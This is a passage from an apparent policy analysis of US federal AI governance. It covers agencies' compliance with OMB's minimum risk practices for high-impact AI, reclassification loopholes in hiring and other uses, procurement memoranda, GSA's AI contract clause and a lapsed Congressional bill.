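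Brookings also found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. This is a poor result, but many of the entries probably describe the situation before the deadline, since agencies began publishing their inventories in January. An agency may also have tested a system but left the field blank.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* is a later account based on inquiries to 28 agencies. Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and had retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every noncompliant use. The duty to stop such uses therefore seems to have had some effect.

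Other agencies' inventories did not match their assurances. NASA said its high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring protocols as unfinished and the independent review as incomplete. The State Department had two high-impact uses left and gave no information about an appeal process for either. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. The Department of Energy reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, both Microsoft Copilot products, so it no longer had to apply the practices to them. Five departments (Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security) had neither answered FedScoop nor posted an update.

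OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) told agencies to report waivers, but waivers were rare. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, which had waived the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The tool needed no waiver because the department had classed it as not high-impact. Agencies may need exemptions more often than the number of waivers suggests, because reclassifying a system is easier than waiving a practice. The Chief AI Officer must justify each waiver to OMB and renew it every year, whereas a less senior official can reclassify a use presumed to be high-impact by writing to the Chief AI Officer, and the agency then publishes a summary.

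Homeland Security is the most troubling case. Before the deadline, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs, but FedScoop reported that ICE had not finished the app's impact assessment. The department did not update its inventory until July 2026, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). By then it had filled in most of the safeguard information for its more than 50 high-impact uses.

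Some of its other changes are hard to defend on the public evidence:

- ICE moved a licence plate reader back to the pilot stage, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. It gave no reason and deleted the fields on safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress".
- Customs and Border Protection decided that a tool for checking travellers' identity was not high-impact after all. It gave no justification and erased the information about safeguards that it had already published.
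- ICE disclosed that it had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025. The previous inventory had listed the tool as not yet deployed.

ICE also retired Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019 to predict whether people awaiting immigration decisions would abscond. It is unclear whether M-25-21 influenced that decision.

Homeland Security therefore either followed the practices between April and July without publicly reporting it, or kept using some tools that OMB had told it to stop using. M-25-21 sets no penalty for continuing to use such tools.

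Audits have provided little evidence about compliance. Lawfare reports that Homeland Security's inspector general found the department had not done enough to demonstrate that its AI systems met the required practices, though the finding may concern the earlier rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, published *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) nine months before the deadline, so the report is more useful as a measure of the workload than of compliance. It shows that reported uses of generative AI at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

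### How classification decides whether the practices apply

Federal hiring shows how the words "principal basis" affect which AI uses count as high-impact. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening and hiring, and many agencies seem to have concluded that any AI in hiring was high-impact. OPM called this "overly cautious" in a blog post, *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. In its August 2026 memorandum, OPM advised that several common uses are generally not high-impact, including drafting job announcements, summarising applications, checking them against minimum qualifications and, under certain conditions, scoring and ranking candidates.

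OPM reasons that the AI is not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the logic and then adopts the result, because the official's own review justifies the decision. OPM says a human signature is not enough, and the use is high-impact if officials in practice approve the AI's output without checking the underlying record.

Suppose an agency receives 400 applications, and its software recommends rejecting 300 of them. If an official reads the applications, reaches a conclusion from them and records the reasons, the agency can classify the software as not high-impact and skip all seven practices. If the official just clicks through the recommendations, all seven apply. The software and the applicants are the same in both cases. (By this reasoning the housing benefit model stays high-impact, because the caseworkers nearly always follow its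 score.)

This is a reasonable reading of M-25-21, and stricter than OPM's enthusiasm for AI might suggest. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool can have a significant effect on an outcome and still not count as high-impact. An official who has just read an AI summary recommending rejection may well read the application differently, even while trying to be independent.

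OPM's test is also in tension with its goal of cutting the average time to hire from 87 days to 80, because officials who examine every application will save less time than officials who trust the software. OPM wavers on which it wants. For résumé screening, it asks for independent review, but it also asks for enough sampling and quality assurance to support "the official's reliance" on the output.

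Another problem is that an agency can find out whether its officials are rubber-stamping the output only by monitoring them, and monitoring is one of the practices it can skip once it has classified the software as not high-impact. OPM partly addresses this with optional model wording that commits the agency to revisiting the classification if tests or audits show that the review is not working.

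Agencies reason the same way outside hiring. The 2025 inventory contains 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then determined were not, and many of the explanations rely on the principal-basis test. Friedler told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. She is probably right, though her question would also cover many trivial tools. The 2024 memorandum she contributed to also used the principal-basis test in its definitions.

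OPM's advice does not bind agencies, which remain responsible for their own classifications, so similar tools can be subject to different rules. ICE labelled its résumé-screening tool high-impact before retiring it in 2026. Another agency could follow OPM's advice and run much the same software without the seven practices, provided that its officials reviewed the applications themselves. It would still have to comply with other laws on federal hiring, such as those on veterans' preference, disability and privacy.

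## Procurement as a way to bind without a new statute, 2024 to 2026

OMB can order an agency to test its AI, but the agency often lacks what it needs to do so. Jason Miller, then a deputy director of OMB, told reporters in 2024 that a contractor would probably build an agency's AI or sell it to the agency, FedScoop reported. In that case, the contractor holds the training data, the test results and often the model. OMB's memoranda do not bind private companies, but an agency can refuse to buy from a company that rejects its terms.

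An agency that uses a model to score housing benefit applications must complete an impact assessment under OMB's memorandum, and it needs a contract that requires the vendor to supply the facts for that assessment. Without the contract term, the vendor can withhold its data, and the agency may have to stop using the model.

### From advice to required terms

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) first issued recommendations on buying AI in M-24-10, which left the contract terms to agencies. Six months later, OMB made some terms compulsory in M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024). According to a footnote, the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for contractors or the public", so a vendor has to meet its requirements only if they are in the vendor's contract.

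OMB released M-24-18, dated September 24, 2024, on October 3 with a White House fact sheet, *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024). Agencies had until November 1 to identify their contracts for rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI, and until December 1 to bring them into compliance. They had about two months from the memo's release to renegotiate with vendors who had already signed and could refuse or ask for more money.

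On April 3, 2025, OMB issued M-25-21 and replaced M-24-18 with M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. The table compares the terms that matter most for the minimum practices.

| | M-24-18 (2024) | M-25-22 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum practices | Contracts for covered AI must comply with M-24-10 | Contracts "must ensure compliance" with the practices for high-impact uses |
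| Existing contracts | Covered contracts had to comply by December 1, 2024 | The rules apply when the agency renews or extends the contract |
| Information from the vendor | Whatever the agency needs to follow the practices, with eight categories to consider | Agencies "should" require enough to complete the impact assessment |
| Testing | The vendor gives the agency access and time, or supplies detailed results | The same |
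| Disclosing test results | The contract must not prevent it | The contract must not prevent it within the government |
| Serious AI incidents | The vendor reports them within 72 hours or in a timely manner, as far as practicable | No equivalent |
| NIST and the AI RMF | Several references, all advisory | No reference |

M-25-22 states the link to the minimum practices more directly than M-24-18 but gives agencies fewer specific tools. OMB also dropped the terms that required vendors to help with notices to individuals and, where appropriate, to supply the results of discrimination tests. In a small change that is important for outsiders, a vendor can apparently now use the contract to stop an agency from publishing test results, which M-24-18 did not allow.

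OMB rescinded M-24-18 at once, but its replacement, M-25-22, applied only to solicitations issued from September 30, 2025, 180 days later, and to renewals after that date. This left a gap for contracts signed in between. An agency that signed a two-year contract for a high-impact system in June 2025, for example, would have had to follow the minimum practices by April 2026, but neither procurement memorandum had required it to obtain the vendor's cooperation. It would have had to negotiate for that cooperation separately or stop using the system.

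M-25-22 does not cover national security systems, most AI for research, AI that a contractor uses incidentally and by its own choice, or common commercial products with some AI inside, such as a word processor that corrects grammar.

OMB drew on NIST more in M-24-18 than in M-24-10, where it had mainly encouraged agencies to consider the AI RMF. M-24-18 referred readers to the AI RMF and the Blueprint for "more specific advice". It also encouraged agencies buying generative AI for general use to ask vendors for test results in nine categories of risk. OMB took these categories, which include false content and information about chemical or biological weapons, from NIST's Generative AI Profile, a supplement to the AI RMF. These provisions use "encouraged", "should" and "may", so the framework stayed voluntary, as it had in M-24-10.

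M-25-22 has none of this. It instead tells an agency's purchasing team to identify risks to the nine principles of Order 13960.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from, including a large catalogue called the Multiple Award Schedule. A standard clause in those contracts can therefore reach many vendors at once. GSA published its first draft of such a clause on March 6, 2026.

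That draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required vendors to supply, on request, system documentation "consistent with NIST AI Risk Management Framework guidelines" and any information the agency needed for the impact assessment under OMB memorandum M-25-21. This came close to writing the AI RMF into vendors' contracts, but vendors only had to hand over existing commercial documentation and did not have to manage their risks as the framework recommends.

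More contentious parts of the draft limited vendors to American AI, including its components, and let the government use the AI for any lawful purpose. They also barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's own policies. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) links the draft's timing to the government's public break with the AI company Anthropic over whether the company had to allow all lawful uses.

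GSA issued a narrower draft in June, in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), and asked for comments by August 3. It covered only large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and only when they processed government data. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA replaced the ban on foreign AI with a duty to maximise the use of American models, and protected trade secrets. It also divided suppliers into developers, operators, integrators and service providers, each with its own flowdown clause. The law firm describes these roles as aligned with the AI RMF, so some of the terms may have come from the framework.

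The flowdown rules drew many of the objections. A contractor might build its product on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, without ever dealing with the model's developer. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called the obligations unworkable for such developers. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, pointed out that contractors would be responsible for AI providers with whom they might have no contract. BSA, which represents software companies, objected to undisclosed government test standards and preferred widely available methods. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also had major concerns, including the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

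GSA then issued the clause as a class deviation, effective October 19, 2026, without waiting for formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes the main terms:

- **Scope.** The clause applies when the government buys AI, including AI-enabled document and productivity tools. It generally leaves out tools that contractors use internally. Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts.
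- **Notice.** The contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes the model perform worse.
- **Testing.** The government may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses.
- **Suspension.** The government may suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft had allowed this only until the vendor fixed the performance problems.
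- **Flowdown.** The requirements pass to subcontractors that handle government data. The main contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors.
- **Liability.** If the government terminates the contract for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs stops at 25 percent of the affected order.

Will's account mentions neither the AI RMF nor the minimum practices. The March draft's reference to the framework may still be there, because the clause still lets the government request documentation on "unbiased AI principles", which that draft listed in the same item. Either way, the rights to test a model and hear about changes would help an agency follow the practices on testing and monitoring.

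However, they would help only with LLMs. Agencies' inventories include many high-impact systems of other kinds, such as face recognition apps and licence plate readers. The housing benefit model is probably a conventional scoring model, so the agency would still have to write its own terms under M-25-22.

### The same terms for a different purpose

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires the LLMs that agencies buy to be truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). OMB followed it in December with memorandum M-26-04, on "unbiased AI principles". According to Crowell & Moring, the memorandum imposes documentation and disclosure obligations on AI contractors and directs agencies to revise their procurement policies.

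The Pentagon issued its own guidance on October 20, 2026. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that it gives contracting staff a template for choosing what vendors must disclose, as well as wording for solicitations and contracts. Under the guidance, compliance with the order is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the wording to the risk.

These rules work much as M-24-18 did. The vendor documents its model, the agency checks it, and the contract sets the penalty. But the purpose is now quite different. In 2024 OMB wanted vendors to show how their systems performed for different demographic groups, while the 2025 order addresses political slant in the systems' answers.

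GSA's March draft required a vendor that lost its contract for breaching the unbiased AI principles to pay reasonable decommissioning costs. It set no such charge for a vendor that withheld what an agency needed for its impact assessment.

GSA removed most of this language from the final clause. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). She thought the removal reflected how unworkable the requirement was, "both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but worried that officials could label content "ideological" to reject a vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology still saw some room for political pressure, though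 much less than before.

### How good a route is procurement?

Procurement is fast. GSA took a little over seven months to get from its first draft to a clause in force, and Will notes that contracting officers could use the text even before the effective date. But GSA can also rescind a deviation without going to Congress, and OMB replaced M-24-18 after about six months. Even so, the new administration kept much of what it inherited, including agencies' right to test what they buy. Friedler and Selbst found the same continuity in the main memoranda. It did not extend to the terms on notice and discrimination, so procurement seems safer for technical practices than for contested rights.

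Speed also reduced public participation, at least at first. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) objected that GSA had released the March draft through a contract update process, with a very short comment period, instead of through traditional rulemaking. GSA says it has been "highly collaborative", and the record partly supports this. It held a listening session, received more than 75 comments on the June draft and changed the clause in ways that commenters had requested. For example, the definition of protected information about government use resembles a test that Tillipman had proposed. Still, GSA chose to make the clause binding before the formal rulemaking, where it would normally have to justify its choices.

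A contract gives the government remedies that a memorandum lacks. Under GSA's clause, an agency can suspend a model immediately, without proving a violation in court. But only the government can use that power. An applicant who is refused housing benefits can't invoke the clause, because the applicant is not a party to the contract. The protection also depends on the agency, because if an official waives a practice or decides that the system is not high-impact, the contract has no minimum practice left to enforce.

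Negotiation can weaken the terms too. GSA's March draft let the agency and vendor revise several paragraphs order by order, including the one with the seven-day notice. According to Harper, the Pentagon justifies flexibility by saying that purchases differ in context and risk. That is a fair reason to vary the amount of testing, but a weaker reason to give up notice that a model has become less safe.

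The government's size should help it obtain good terms. In October 2026, GSA secured a 40 percent discount on usage of Anthropic's models with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). The discount shows that the government can bargain over price, but a vendor may resist more firmly over access to its model. The deal also came less than eight months after the March draft and the dispute with the company, which suggests that the government did not want to go long without a leading supplier.

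GSA's retreat on foreign components, licensing and flowdown also shows vendors' influence on the clause. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, told Will that parts of the final version could still make it harder for companies to enter the public sector market. Tillipman also recognises that protecting government information can deter vendors. Some of the concessions improved the clause, but the concessions also limit how much the government can demand.

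Finally, procurement requirements cover only AI that the government buys. OMB states that M-25-22 does not govern how agencies regulate AI outside government. A private landlord could use the same model to screen tenants without following any of the practices. Vendors might give all their customers the documentation they prepare for agencies, which would spread the benefit, or they could sell the government a separate version. There is little evidence yet about which they will do.

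### The statute Congress did not pass

Two bills in Congress would have bound agencies more directly, by making them incorporate the AI RMF itself into their management of AI risks, with guidelines from NIST and instructions from OMB. Senators Jerry Moran and Mark Warner introduced the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act in November 2023, and Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues introduced a House version in January 2024.

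The two bills would also have bound vendors through contracts. The federal procurement policy office would have drafted terms requiring suppliers to act consistently with the framework and to give agencies appropriate access to data, models and parameters for testing. Changes to the government-wide acquisition regulation would have followed. Both bills lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025, and no version appears to have become law since.

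The Act would have been harder to reverse than a memorandum, because a new president cannot repeal a statute. It would also have settled whether agencies must use the AI RMF. But it might have required less of them in practice, because the framework sets no limit on risk. OMB's memoranda list specific steps and require agencies to stop using high-impact AI that does not comply.

A statute would not have fixed the framework's content either, since NIST can revise the AI RMF, as the administration's AI Action Plan asked it to do in 2025. A stronger bill would have written the minimum practices and the duty to stop into law and used the framework as guidance for carrying them out.
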